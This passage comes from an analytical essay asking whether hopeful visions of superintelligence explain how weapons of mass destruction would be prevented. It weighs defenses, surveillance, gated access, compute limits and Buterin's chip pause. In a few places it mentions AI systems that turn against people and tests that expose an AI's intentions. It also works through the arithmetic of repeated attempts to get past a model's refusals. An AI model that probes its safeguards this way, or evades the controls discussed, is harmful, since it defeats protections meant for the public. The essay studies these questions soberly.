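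They also disagree about timing. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install lamps, filters and sensors in buildings. Kokotajlo expects power to be concentrated in too few companies by then, and fears that a defender six months behind would lose. Tom Davidson replies that large physical projects take years, so a six-month lag seems tolerable. Abram Demski doubts that people could trust the defenses, since in this scenario the defenses would come from the same AIs that were planning the attack.

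Demski's objection depends on a superintelligence that has turned against people, which optimistic futures usually assume won't happen. Yudkowsky's objection, in a comment on Kokotajlo's post, is harder to avoid. He points out that even after Covid, governments didn't shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest massively in defenses against the next pandemic. So a society rich enough to protect every building may still not do it.

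Buterin recognizes part of this problem. He says his defenses require local security forces that the leading AI doesn't control, computer systems that it can't immediately hack, and a population that still wants to defend itself. He is unusually optimistic about hacking. Attackers would have an advantage if only they had a superintelligent bug-finder, but if everyone has one, developers can find and fix bugs before they release their software.

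To keep the public willing to defend itself, Buterin suggests personal AI systems that run on people's own devices and warn them about manipulation. Kokotajlo replies that in the ending Buterin criticizes, nobody has worked out how to make an AI loyal to anyone. An author who assumes that superintelligence turned out well can answer this objection more easily, but still has to explain why a loyal assistant wouldn't help its owner make a weapon.

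### When one weapon has no affordable defense

Buterin says his arguments about biology don't cover mirror life or mosquito-sized killer drones. He thinks it is clearer how to defend against these, but doesn't describe the defenses in any detail.

A world that relies only on defense needs a defense against every weapon its residents can make. Suppose there are ten such weapons, and each has a 95 percent chance of having an affordable defense. If these chances are independent, the chance that all the weapons have one is 60 percent, and with 20 weapons it falls to 36 percent.

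Attackers can also switch weapons. In the attack model, universal access led to 80 successful attacks a year. If attackers were divided evenly among four weapons, perfect defenses against three of them would leave 20. If all the attackers then moved to the fourth weapon, the number would return to 80.

Society could probably survive the fourth weapon if it killed a few hundred people at a time. Air filters would be useless against "easy nukes", and the best physical defense might be to live far apart, as the survivors do in Bostrom's optimistic version. If a single use could end civilization, dispersal might not help either. People would have to restrict who could make the weapon or hope that nobody tried, and to restrict it they would again have to decide how closely to watch people.

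Cost matters as much as whether a defense exists. An attacker has to make a weapon once, while defenders may have to equip every home, school and train. Cheap robots could make both filters and weapons almost free. Buterin's strategy works if progress lowers the cost of defense faster than the cost of attack, at least for weapons capable of mass destruction. Nobody can know whether that will hold for weapons that haven't been invented.

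### Shields that watch one another

*Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, 2024) is a simpler version of a book Duettmann published with Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson. She says it explores many of the d/acc community's themes. Its chapter *Defend Against Physical Threats* (Foresight Institute) describes two traps. In the first, "small kills all", ever smaller groups gain the power to destroy civilization. In the second, people create a world government to prevent this, and it becomes a single point of failure. Its power would attract people who want to abuse it, and even a well-meaning government would be a target for extortion.

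Duettmann, Miller and Peterson propose a "multipolar active shield" to avoid both traps. Sensors would monitor how people use dangerous technologies, but the data would stay encrypted unless something crossed an agreed tripwire. Robots would then stop the attack. Many separate parties would run parts of the shield, and these parts would also monitor one another. If one part misused its robots, the others would combine to overpower it.

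This is structured transparency with several competing watchers. It has a small precedent at the US National Security Agency, where William Binney developed a prototype called ThinThread. It would have kept people's data encrypted until a judge found probable cause to connect them with a serious crime. The agency canceled it and eventually used a system without those protections. The prototype suggests that such privacy tools are at least somewhat realistic, though a powerful agency may not want them.

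The three authors call the surveillance they would need "almost unimaginable" and accept that homes may not remain private. It would have to be this extensive because making a weapon and making a medicine can look the same except at the scale of molecules, and someone could make a great many weapons in a small building. They want people to resist such a system, and offer their design in case that resistance fails.

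Under the definitions used here, this future includes policing, but not by a single police force. That difference is important because it gives a better answer to the question of who controls the protection. But a resident whose kitchen is full of sensors may not care much whether five organizations own the sensors or one does.

Mutual watching also works better against violence than against spying, because the other parties can see one party's robots attack somebody but may not notice it secretly copying private data. If every party buys the same software, one flaw could disable everyone's protection at once.

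The start of deployment may be the most dangerous period. A country that deployed its shield before its rivals might be able to disarm them, so each country would have a reason to strike before the other side was ready. This is the "safe first strike" problem again, and Foresight Institute's chapter offers "no simple answer" to it. *Coercive Cooperation* is more hopeful about relations between rival powers. It suggests that advanced AI could produce huge numbers of precisely constrained weapons and let each side verify the other's. That could keep the peace once both sides had the weapons, but they would first have to get through the period when only one side had them.

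The chapter ends with a more relaxed argument that voluntary safety rules are enough if 99 percent of people follow them, because the rest of civilization can deal with the 1 percent who don't. This may be true of careless scientists, but it doesn't work for a weapon that one person can use to end civilization, since 1 percent of the world population is about 80 million people.

Foresight Institute has also published a d/acc scenario for 2035, by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, in which coordination technologies drive progress in science, governance and infrastructure. They consulted Buterin, among others, and present the scenario as a plausible path, not their preferred one. Better coordination could address Yudkowsky's complaint by helping communities agree to pay for filters and vaccines before a disaster. It couldn't stop someone who doesn't want to cooperate, so the scenario's safety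 would still depend on how good the defenses are.

### Guarding the models and the materials

Amodei is less confident in such defenses, at least for now. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he supports work on early detection, cleaner air and faster vaccines. But a disease can do most of its damage before anyone organizes a response, so he expects prevention to be the main protection until technology shifts the balance toward defense.

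His first layer of prevention is training models not to help with biological weapons, along with separate filters that block such help. The second is requiring DNA companies to screen their orders. He also wants laws that require AI companies to disclose their safety practices and the risks they find, followed by stricter rules if evidence of a particular danger becomes strong enough.

Amodei regards AI-enabled autocracy as one of the greatest dangers of powerful AI. He wants democracies to use AI to defend themselves, but thinks they should never use it for mass surveillance of their own citizens. A future built on his essay would therefore try to prevent the misuse of dangerous tools without universal policing.

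Two imperfect layers of defense can together stop nearly all attacks. If model safeguards stopped 95 percent of would-be attackers, and DNA screening independently stopped 95 percent of the rest, only one in 400 would get through. In the example where everyone has access, successful attacks would fall from 80 a year to 0.2. That still leaves an 18 percent chance of at least one attack each year, which is far too high for a pathogen that could devastate civilization. If only 1 percent of people had access, the same two layers would bring the yearly risk down to about 0.2 percent.

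Screening has performed much worse than this. In the influenza test that Amodei cites, only about 5 percent of the companies stopped the order. The layers may not be independent either. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) warns that people can download and modify open models, and that sequences designed with AI can evade traditional screening. One unguarded model could therefore help someone get past both layers. The commission describes these as gaps "that no single intervention can close" and calls for a strategy that also includes detection, response and recovery.

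Gated access is also only as good as the least careful provider, because attackers will use whichever company doesn't refuse them. NTI (2025), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises Anthropic's efforts but notes that other companies may not be as responsible. It also says the Biological Weapons Convention lacks the capabilities and agility to manage the problem. Transparency rules would help regulators identify a careless company, but someone would still need the power to stop it, even if it operates in another country.

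Gated access could still be very useful if cities installed Buterin's filters in the two years or less before open models catch up. An imagined future that still relies on gated access decades after superintelligence needs an explanation for why nobody ever released, stole or rebuilt a comparable model.

### Keeping tools and stopping short of superintelligence

Another way to avoid policing what people do with superintelligence is not to build it. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He would keep powerful AI tools that lack this combination and block the development of systems that have it. A program can be very good at predicting the shapes of proteins, for example, without being able to run a company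 or pursue plans of its own.

The main control is over computing power. Aguirre proposes limiting the training of a model to 10^27 calculations and capping the computing power used to run it. Developers whose systems combined all three qualities would also face much stricter legal liability.

Foresight Institute explores a similar future in its "Tool AI" pathway, a companion to its d/acc scenario. In this future, people get many of the benefits they expect from human-level AI through controllable systems with limited agency. Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI with Beatrice Erkers* (2025) discusses how the two pathways could be combined. They seem to complement each other well, since delaying dangerous AI would leave more time to build defenses.

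If Nielsen is right that superintelligence would speed up the discovery of a recipe for ruin, stopping short of superintelligence would slow that discovery. People would also keep the ability to change course. But a tool can be dangerous without being general or autonomous, as the small models that already design viruses suggest. Aguirre's combination of three qualities is a sensible test for machines that might escape human control, but not for tools that might help a person commit mass murder. A world with only tool AI would still need safeguards on biology.

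Better training methods would also weaken a fixed limit on computing. A model that takes 10^27 calculations to train today would take a hundredth as many after a little over four years at the slowest rate of improvement that Barnett cites, or after about 13 months at the fastest. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, which would bring smaller companies, universities and eventually individuals under the rules.

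Buterin proposes an emergency brake, which he would use only if liability laws weren't enough. Each industrial AI chip would contain a component that stops it from running unless it receives new signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies couldn't let one country's army continue while stopping everybody else. By withholding the signatures, they could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

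The design is clever because it makes favoritism technically difficult, but it also lets any one of the three bodies shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. A government could threaten or bribe one of them, and hospitals and power companies might by then depend on the chips. Buterin's plan to decentralize defense would therefore include a central switch, although the power to stop machines is much less dangerous than the power to also direct a police force.

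He calls both liability and the pause "temporary stopgaps", because he thinks that what is possible on a supercomputer today will probably be possible on a laptop in five years. The pause would give time to develop filters, vaccines and secure software, which his world would depend on for long-term safety.

### Choosing what to invent

Some futures might need neither special defenses nor limits on who can use dangerous technology, because nobody ever invents a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. If the Friendly World Hypothesis is correct, ordinary police, careful engineering and quick repairs should be enough.

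An author can coherently assume that the world is friendly, but showing it is harder. Humanity's survival so far doesn't settle the question, since the urn may still contain a black ball. A stronger argument would explain why defenses tend to become cheaper as attacks do, or why highly destructive technologies tend to require scarce materials. It would also have to cover biology, where neither pattern is assured.

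Nielsen calls his own attitude wise optimism. A wise optimist expects technology to do a great deal of good and takes its dangers seriously enough to work on safety as well as new capabilities. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, praises Buterin for combining ideas usually seen as opposed, such as slowing down and going faster. This attitude makes it easier to notice a vulnerability, but doesn't guarantee that there will be an affordable way to close it that preserves freedom.

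Ćirković proposed metatechnological mapping in the PhilSci Archive in 2024 as a way to look for black balls in advance. If the map were accurate, governments could restrict a few paths of research and leave people free to explore the others. Such restrictions would be far less intrusive than a freedom tag.

Some fields may allow this kind of foresight. The active shield proposal predicts that researchers will simulate advanced nanotechnology long before anybody can build it. This "designing ahead" could give engineers time to prepare defenses. It might not work as well in biology, where people can sometimes make something soon after learning how. There was little time in Bostrom's story of "easy nukes" either, because the experiment that revealed the danger also showed how to cause it.

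The map would also be dangerous. Researchers would have to learn enough about a technology to be confident that it works before marking it as forbidden, and a thief could use their results as a list of weapons. Keeping the map secret would require guards and background checks. It would also make the restrictions hard to justify to the public, since scientists would learn that a subject was off limits without being told why, though they might guess the reason, as Szilard's students did.

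Restrictions also have to survive competition. Buterin argues that in a world that isn't totalitarian, whoever finds a deniable way to continue restricted work gets ahead of those who stop. He accepts that restraint can work for a while, citing the limited spread of nuclear weapons. That limit has depended on inspectors and on materials that are hard to make. A map would work best for technologies with similar bottlenecks, and worst for a dangerous idea that someone could test with ordinary equipment.

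### Whether access control is policing

None of the more developed proposals gets by without any monitoring or enforcement. The table compares what each one still controls.

| Future | What it still watches or controls | What it needs from states | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin's d/acc | Viruses in air and wastewater; industrial chips in an emergency | A treaty on advanced hardware | Refuses policing, if the defenses work |
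| Multipolar active shield | Dangerous activities everywhere, possibly including homes | Deployment by all sides at once | Accepts policing, but not by one authority |
| Amodei's safeguards | AI requests, DNA orders and AI companies | Similar rules in every country with dangerous models | Refuses policing of the public; polices access to tools |
| Aguirre's tool AI | Large chips, data centers and developers | An enforceable limit on superintelligence | Refuses policing of the public; polices computing |
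| Mapping technologies | Selected research, and the map itself | Agreement on which research to forbid | Refuses policing, if there are few black balls and each has a bottleneck |

A critic could say that these futures still rely on policing and only change who does it. Guards at a data center police the people who use it. A DNA company that checks orders does some of an investigator's work. An AI model polices its user when it refuses a dangerous request, and does so more clearly when it reports the user to the authorities. A ban on superintelligence also requires global governance, because somebody must be able to inspect a country's data centers and stop a government that cheats.

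Defenders of these proposals can reply that controlling a few dangerous things differs in kind from watching everyone. A pharmacist checks prescriptions for certain drugs, but nobody monitors the customer at home. A few dozen DNA companies are much easier to inspect than 8 billion people, and a person who never orders DNA doesn't have to deal with the inspectors. Limits on industrial chips affect even fewer people directly. Buterin wants to keep spy chips and kill switches out of consumer laptops, and thinks the nuisance of getting a new signature every week would discourage governments from extending his scheme to those laptops.

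Targeted control also has a narrower purpose. A tyrant could use the High-tech Panopticon to find dissidents almost immediately, whereas a list of DNA orders or a count of chips reveals very little about anyone's politics. Laws on access can also be public, so people know what is forbidden and can challenge a refusal in court. These are good reasons to prefer targeted control, even if it counts as policing.

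The reply is weaker for AI assistants than for chips or DNA. People may ask a superintelligent assistant about their health, their marriage and their political plans. Checking every request therefore reveals much more about them than checking DNA orders does, and perhaps more than a camera worn around the neck would. If nearly everyone uses such an assistant all day, checking access to it comes close to watching everyone.

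A model that refuses a request without reporting it can forget the request immediately, which protects privacy but lets the same person keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of getting past the safeguard, the chance of succeeding at least once is 63 percent after 100 attempts and 95 percent after 300. To prevent this, the provider has to recognize repeated attempts, which means keeping some record of who made them. It may then close the account, and if the person moves to another provider, the companies will want to share the record.

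At that point, someone whose request is refused by one company comes under suspicion at others too, and the arithmetic of false alarms applies. A society could limit the damage by keeping records only of requests about weapons of mass destruction and requiring a court order before anyone identifies the user. But the system would still have to read the other requests to decide that they were harmless.

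Targeted control is an alternative to the Panopticon as long as dangerous capabilities require large data centers, rare materials or a small number of suppliers. If a laptop and a common household machine become enough to obtain those capabilities, the authorities can either monitor laptops and households or stop trying to control access. The second choice avoids universal policing, but leaves people with only the filters, vaccines and other defenses they have already built.

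## Imagined futures that never face the choice

Many hopeful accounts of life after superintelligence never address the choice between monitoring households and relying on vaccines and air filters. They describe cures, abundance and free time, but don't explain what keeps people from using the same technology to make weapons.

Imagined futures leave out the choice in different ways. Some authors start by assuming that people have already solved the problem. Others know about the danger but set it aside to write about the benefits. A few promise superintelligence to everyone without saying what would stop anyone from misusing it. Readers can allow for an assumption if the author states it, but otherwise they might not notice it.

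### Assuming that people have solved the problem

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for if machines could do everything better than they can. He supposes that humanity develops superintelligence safely, governs it well and uses the wealth it brings well. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, describes this premise as success with the technological, moral and political challenges of advanced AI. Bostrom's answers include intense pleasure, the appreciation of beauty, games with self-imposed rules, and traditions that count only if people keep them up themselves.

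In *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Bostrom says his book "just brackets" the practical difficulties of reaching utopia. One of these is governance, which he describes partly as making sure that people don't use obedient AI for war, oppression or other harm. He thinks most effort should go into reaching a good future safely, but that somebody should also ask what comes afterward.

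Bostrom states his assumption about governance openly, so this is a reasonable way to do philosophy. But the kind of governance also affects how good the solved world is. A life of games and beautiful music is different if everyone has to wear a freedom tag that monitors them constantly. Many people think privacy is part of what makes life worth living, so they can't fully judge Bostrom's utopia without knowing who, if anyone, is monitoring its inhabitants.

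Bostrom says human nature would become "entirely malleable" in the solved world, where technology is mature. A technology that could rewrite anyone's motives might shrink the apocalyptic residual to zero and make monitoring unnecessary. But somebody would still have to make sure that every dangerous person accepted the treatment, which might take as much monitoring as preventing attacks. The same technology could also let someone create a new mind that wanted to destroy everything.

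In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Bostrom says he expects more surveillance, whether or not it is a good thing. Security agencies have been able to record everybody's phone calls for decades, but a human analyst had to review the records of each person of interest. He thinks current AI could analyze what everyone writes, work out what they think of the government and feed the results into a system that punishes them for their views.

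When the interviewer asks for a good version, Bostrom suggests a small village or a kibbutz, where people know a lot about one another. On a larger scale, this might produce a world without crime, where a swindler couldn't move on to new victims. He instinctively sympathizes with people who defy the state, but he says he doesn't know which arrangement would make the future go best. The village is a flattering comparison because villagers can watch one another and can usually move away, while a global system might allow neither.

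Bostrom thinks advanced AI is the most likely route to a "singleton", his term for a world coordinated at the highest level. AI might make one actor strong enough to impose itself on everyone else, or it might make it easier for many actors to agree. He knows of few things people could do today that would make a large difference to global coordination.

Bostrom also says that if there is a black ball, it will probably come from intermediate AI, such as a tool for designing biological weapons, before superintelligence arrives. A superintelligence that turned out well could then protect people against many other dangers, which helps explain why he can assume the solved world is safe. But if superintelligence protects people by stopping attackers, the inhabitants of the solved world have probably accepted policing and play their games under something like the Sysop.

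### Leaving the risks for another essay

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei is just as open about what he leaves out. He begins by saying that he thinks and talks a lot about the risks of powerful AI, so people sometimes take him for a pessimist. He focuses on risks because he sees them as the only thing standing between humanity and a fundamentally positive future. The essay then describes what a world with powerful AI might look like "if everything goes right".

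Amodei had a good reason to write his essay. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* argues that people who warn about AI usually mention its benefits only in vague phrases such as "curing disease", so readers never learn what they would be taking the risks for. It describes his essay as one of the most sophisticated and concrete attempts to fill this gap.

Amodei has since written a sequel about the risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) says he wrote it to jar readers and set out the risks in detail, and reports that he is still optimistic. His position doesn't seem to have changed much, because the first essay already treated the risks as serious. The two essays describe a future in which people reject universal policing and rely on AI models with safeguards and screening of DNA orders.

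Taken alone, the earlier, hopeful essay does not address the choice. The two essays appeared about 15 months apart, and someone who reads only the first will learn that the risks exist, but not what it would take to deal with them.

### Promising access to everyone

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published *Personal Superintelligence* on July 30, 2025. He wants everyone to have a superintelligence that helps them achieve their goals, create what they want to see in the world and become the person they hope to be. He contrasts this with a future in which a central system automates all valuable work and people live on handouts.

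He concedes in two sentences that superintelligence will raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta will need to be rigorous about mitigating the risks and careful about what it chooses to open source. He doesn't say what the concerns are. In the next sentence, which begins with "Still", he argues that building a free society requires empowering people as much as possible.

Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, reads Zuckerberg's remark about open source as a sign that Meta might release fewer of its models. That would matter a lot because it would allow gated access, but the letter doesn't commit Meta to releasing fewer.

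Zuckerberg also argues in Meta's letter that progress has always come from people pursuing their individual aspirations. This is a good argument for giving power to most people. But members of the apocalyptic residual also have aspirations, and he doesn't say how their personal superintelligences would respond to those aspirations.

Zuckerberg expects people's main computers to become glasses that see what the wearer sees, hear what the wearer hears and interact with them throughout the day. These glasses could also help the police, because they have almost the same equipment as Bostrom's freedom tag. They are supposed to serve the wearer, but a government that wanted a High-tech Panopticon would find much of the hardware already in place. Zuckerberg's world therefore has many of the dangers of universal surveillance, but he doesn't promise the protection that such surveillance is meant to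 provide.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, concedes more in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He says there are "serious challenges" and that people need to solve the safety issues "technically and societally". He warns that a small flaw in an AI's goals could do a lot of harm when hundreds of millions of people use it. He also expects whole classes of jobs to disappear and some things to go "really wrong". But the harms he describes come from badly designed machines and economic disruption, and he never mentions someone using a well-designed machine to kill people.

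He had certainly thought about the larger problem. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that superintelligence would bring greater benefits and dangers than earlier technologies, and that it was a good time to start thinking about how to govern it. His September 2026 promise to admit independent evaluators leaves open how widely he would now distribute a superintelligence and what would stop its users from attacking people.

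### Worlds written for a contest

In 2022, the Future of Life Institute held a contest for hopeful futures that all had to follow the same rules. According to the institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, 144 teams from 44 countries entered, and 20 entries reached the final. The organizers thought the media mostly depicted terrible futures and wanted people to imagine plausible good ones.

Every entry had to be set in 2045, at least five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything a human can. The United States, the European Union and China had to have kept a steady but uneasy balance of power. Entries could not include major wars or other global catastrophes, or depict a dystopia. Entrants wrote a timeline from 2022 to 2045, two short stories about a day in someone's life and answers to a set of questions. They also had to make a picture,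 video, piece of music or other non-text work.

The rules excluded a catastrophic attack before anyone started writing. The organizers said they had done this so that entrants would concentrate on how the world had avoided disaster. Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes* lists 14 questions, some of which resemble those in the test used here:

| Question in the test | What the contest asked |
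|---|---|
| Does the technology allow mass destruction? | Nothing directly, though entrants had to describe a new technology and a major problem that AI had solved |
| Who has access? | Whether one AI system, a few or many are the most powerful |
| What stops the apocalyptic residual? | Nothing directly, though entrants had to explain how AGI stayed safe and controlled |
| What stops states? | How the world avoided arms races and wars |
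| What does protection cost, and who controls it? | Who makes national decisions, and which human rights people enjoy more or less than in 2022 |

Another question was about how countries had changed the way they governed new technologies. Entrants could have explained in their answer how the world stops lone attackers, but they didn't have to, and most answers had to be under 250 words.

Mako Yass wrote the winning entry, *To Light*. Future of Life Institute's *What if AI-enabled life extension allowed some people to live forever?* describes tests that reveal what an AI system intends and expects before anyone releases it. Researchers might report, for example, that a new system expects humans to be extinct within 50 years of its release. Yass hopes that such a shock would lead to a global alliance for building safe AI. BlueDot Impact, which summarizes several of the entries, calls the alliance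 AWSAI.

Yass says the biggest problem left after people have made AI safe is that some of them refuse a medicine that would keep them alive. The medicine, Brightmoss, is a living substance designed by AI that cures diseases, and drones shaped like doves hand out free packets of it. In a comment on Wagner, in *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, he mentions that the first distribution of Brightmoss was illegal. If somebody could get a living, AI-designed substance to the public illegally, the story needs an explanation for why nobody used the same methods to spread a disease.

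*Peace Through Prophecy*, a second-place entry by Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley, is about making governments more competent. In Wagner's summary, governments make wiser decisions by using AI research tools and prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Other countries copy the reforms to grow as fast as their rivals. According to BlueDot Impact, American and Chinese military AI systems then provoke each other and start a minor war in which a few ships are sunk. The countries eventually reach an agreement, the Delphi accords, about AI systems that don't do what people want.

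Wagner gives the poor response to viral pandemics as one reason to want better governments. This partly answers Yudkowsky's doubt that governments would pay for defenses, since wiser ones probably would. The summary leaves out whether these governments paid for them, or whether they also decided to watch laboratories. The Future of Life Institute's *What if new governance mechanisms helped us coordinate?* (2023) describes the world as mainly about community.

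*Core Central*, another second-place entry, puts a single AGI in charge of the world. The Future of Life Institute says this eventually moves the world "beyond" nation states, which would remove the problem of states attacking one another. CSER, a research center on existential risk at the University of Cambridge, describes humanlike machines called avatars that work as teachers, doctors, therapists and companions. The avatars exchange information with the central system almost constantly.

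An avatar that works as a therapist and reports to a world government could learn more about a planned attack than a camera could. *Core Central* therefore already describes most of what policing would require. But the team presents the avatars as helpers and does not say whether the central system uses what they learn to stop attacks.

At least three of the eight winners therefore have a world institution or a global agreement. *To Light* also tests AI systems, and *Core Central* has machines that could watch the population. The published summaries of these three worlds include no plan for stopping individuals who want to cause mass death. The summaries are much shorter than the entries, so this count is better evidence of what the entrants and organizers chose to emphasize than of what the entries contain.

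Other winners focused on very different subjects. *AI for the People* is about talking with animals, according to Future of Life Institute's *What if AI enabled us to communicate with animals?* Future of Life Institute's *What if we designed and built AI in an inclusive way?* (2023) introduces *Crossing Points* with questions about who takes part in designing AI. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Future of Life Institute describes powerful but ultimately limited AI tools that make it harder to tell what is real. Like the tools in Aguirre's proposal, these tools would still need safeguards against biological misuse.

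### The five questions applied to Altman's essay

*The Gentle Singularity* is the best of these works for a full test, because Altman recommends a policy that includes wide access to superintelligence. He proposes first solving the alignment problem, by which he means robustly guaranteeing that AI systems act toward "what we collectively really want over the long-term". He then proposes making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated with any person, company or country.

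The technology Altman imagines would almost certainly allow mass destruction, if weapons capable of it are possible at all. He describes machines that find cures, robots that build more robots, and a decade of research done in a year or even a month. He writes that with abundant intelligence, abundant energy and good governance, people could theoretically have anything else. Developing a cure for any disease would require understanding what makes diseases deadly, and the robots could do the laboratory work.

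In the future Altman describes, everyone has access to superintelligence. He expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity, and says that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours. At 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a million such queries would cost $17. Even if a superintelligent answer took a thousand times as much energy, its electricity would cost less than 2 cents, so price would not discourage an attacker who needed to ask many questions.

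He doesn't say whether people would rent superintelligence from a provider or run it themselves. OpenAI's business suggests they would rent it, so providers would control who has access. But if no company or country is allowed to have too much of it, there will be many providers, and some may be careless.

He also predicts that experts who use the new tools will probably still be much better than novices at things like writing software. That wouldn't provide much protection here, because a novice with a superintelligent assistant only has to be good enough to make a weapon that works, even if an expert with the same help could make a better one.

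**What stops the apocalyptic residual?** Altman offers three possible answers, though he doesn't present them as such. The best is in his definition of alignment. An AI that acted on what people collectively want would refuse to help one person kill millions. This would work only if every widely available superintelligence put the collective ahead of its user and nobody could remove that priority. It also conflicts with giving users a lot of freedom, at least for some requests.

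He next answers that users would be free only within "broad bounds" that society has to decide on. A ban on making weapons of mass destruction would surely be one of them. But he doesn't say who would enforce the bounds, and members of the apocalyptic residual won't respect them voluntarily.

He also relies on resilience, expecting people to make plenty of mistakes and then learn and adapt quickly. In the attack model, universal access led to 80 successful attacks a year. Even if society learned so well that each successful attack halved the rate of later ones, it would take seven attacks to bring the rate below one a year. Civilization could survive seven attacks that each destroyed a city, but perhaps not seven attacks with a pathogen.

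Altman's essay contains very little about what would stop states from attacking each other. He mentions good governance in parentheses and wants no country to have too much superintelligence. Spreading it among countries would make a dominant power less likely, but several governments with robot factories and superintelligent weapon designers could easily end up in the first-strike game. To avoid that, they would need inspections, a treaty or forces that could survive an attack, none of which he mentions.

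**What do people give up for the protection, and who controls it?** He describes no protection, so the people in his world give up nothing for it and never face the choice. He wants a public conversation about the bounds to start as soon as possible, which suggests that he would like society to be in control.

### Sentences that would let it pass

Adding a few sentences to Altman's essay would be enough to change the verdict. The table lists some possible additions, none of them written by Altman. With the first, second, fourth and last, the essay could describe a future in which people accept policing. With the third in place of the second, it would describe one in which people refuse policing and rely on defenses.

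| Sentence to add | What it would cost |
|---|---|
| "The machines that design our medicines could also design a plague." | The singularity no longer seems so gentle |
| "Only licensed providers may run a superintelligence, and they report anyone who keeps trying to make such a weapon." | Nobody has a fully private assistant, and a few companies keep much of the power |
| "We waited to release it until every building had clean air and every city could make a vaccine within weeks." | People wait years longer for the benefits, and may still have no defense against some weapons |
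| "International inspectors can enter any data center and shut it down." | Governments give up some sovereignty, and OpenAI gives up control of its own computers |
| "Courts decide what providers may report, and independent auditors check that they obey." | Investigations take longer, and auditors see some private information |

Reporting users would damage the essay's appeal most. Altman wants to build an extremely personalized "brain for the world". People would tell it nearly everything, so it could become the most effective informer anyone has ever had. If it had eight billion users and wrongly reported only one in a million each year, it would still report 8,000 innocent people annually, as many as there are in the attack model's whole residual.

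Waiting for defenses would be easier to reconcile with the essay. The wait could fit between Altman's two steps. People would make superintelligence safe, use it to prepare their cities and only then give it to everyone. The eventual world would look much like the one he describes. But somebody would have to guard superintelligence in the meantime, which would concentrate power in the way he wants to avoid, and some people would die waiting for cures.

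Most of what makes his future attractive would survive either change. He says that in the 2030s people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. They could do all of that in a world with inspected data centers, and they would still have better medicine and far more wealth. They would mainly lose some privacy, some time and the idea that nobody has to be in charge.

### Whether a hopeful picture needs a security plan

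An obvious objection is that the test is too strict. An essay about a better future doesn't have to solve biosecurity, and good futures are already hard to imagine. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Bostrom says most people could name several dystopias but would have trouble naming a single utopia. If every hopeful writer had to deal with every possible weapon first, there would be even fewer utopias.

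Vivid pictures of disaster can also frighten people into reacting to the mere possibility of harm and ignoring how likely it is. The Future of Life Institute ran its contest partly for this reason. It wanted hopeful material to use alongside its warnings.

These are good reasons not to demand technical detail, and they are enough for a story meant only to be enjoyed. But all of these works are supposed to influence decisions. The Future of Life Institute hoped to find policies in the winning entries, and says that several of its existing policy projects began at an earlier worldbuilding event. Even Bostrom told The Cognitive Revolution that his book has a "secret purpose" of preparing people in an AI company, a government or some wider group to decide what future they want. Those people would need to know whether the future they were choosing included universal surveillance.

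A commenter on the Future of Life Institute's announcement used Covid to illustrate the danger of planning around optimistic stories. If someone had asked for such stories in January 2020, the commenter argued, writers would have set the variables to "easy mode" by imagining a less infectious virus, more effective vaccines and people who followed the rules more closely. A government that relied on those stories might have ordered lockdowns harsh enough to hurt the economy but too weak to control the disease.

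The commenter's proposed rule is fair for hopeful writing in general. Writers may let people do very difficult things, because readers can still aim for them, but they shouldn't reach a good outcome by assuming that the world is easier than it is. Wagner, who entered the contest after this exchange, admitted that his own world partly relied on that assumption.

By this standard, the global alliance in *To Light* is acceptable, even if it is unlikely, because governments could try to build one. But Altman's claim that society is resilient and adapts quickly is a prediction about how much damage people can survive. Nobody can make it true by agreeing with it, because its truth depends on which weapons turn out to be possible.

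Altman and Zuckerberg have less excuse than a novelist, since they run companies that build the technology. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from the sympathetic newsletter Faster, Please!, notes that Altman is hardly disinterested and that his essay is meant to persuade as well as inform. The blogger Zvi is much harsher in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, accusing Altman of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when the default is that it won't be.

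Zvi's claim about the default is as hard to prove as Altman's optimism, since nobody knows whether the world is vulnerable. But an author should still acknowledge the tradeoff, which doesn't require settling that question or presenting a plan for disaster. One sentence would be enough, saying either that the author is betting that no such weapon exists or that people will have to give something up to be safe from it.
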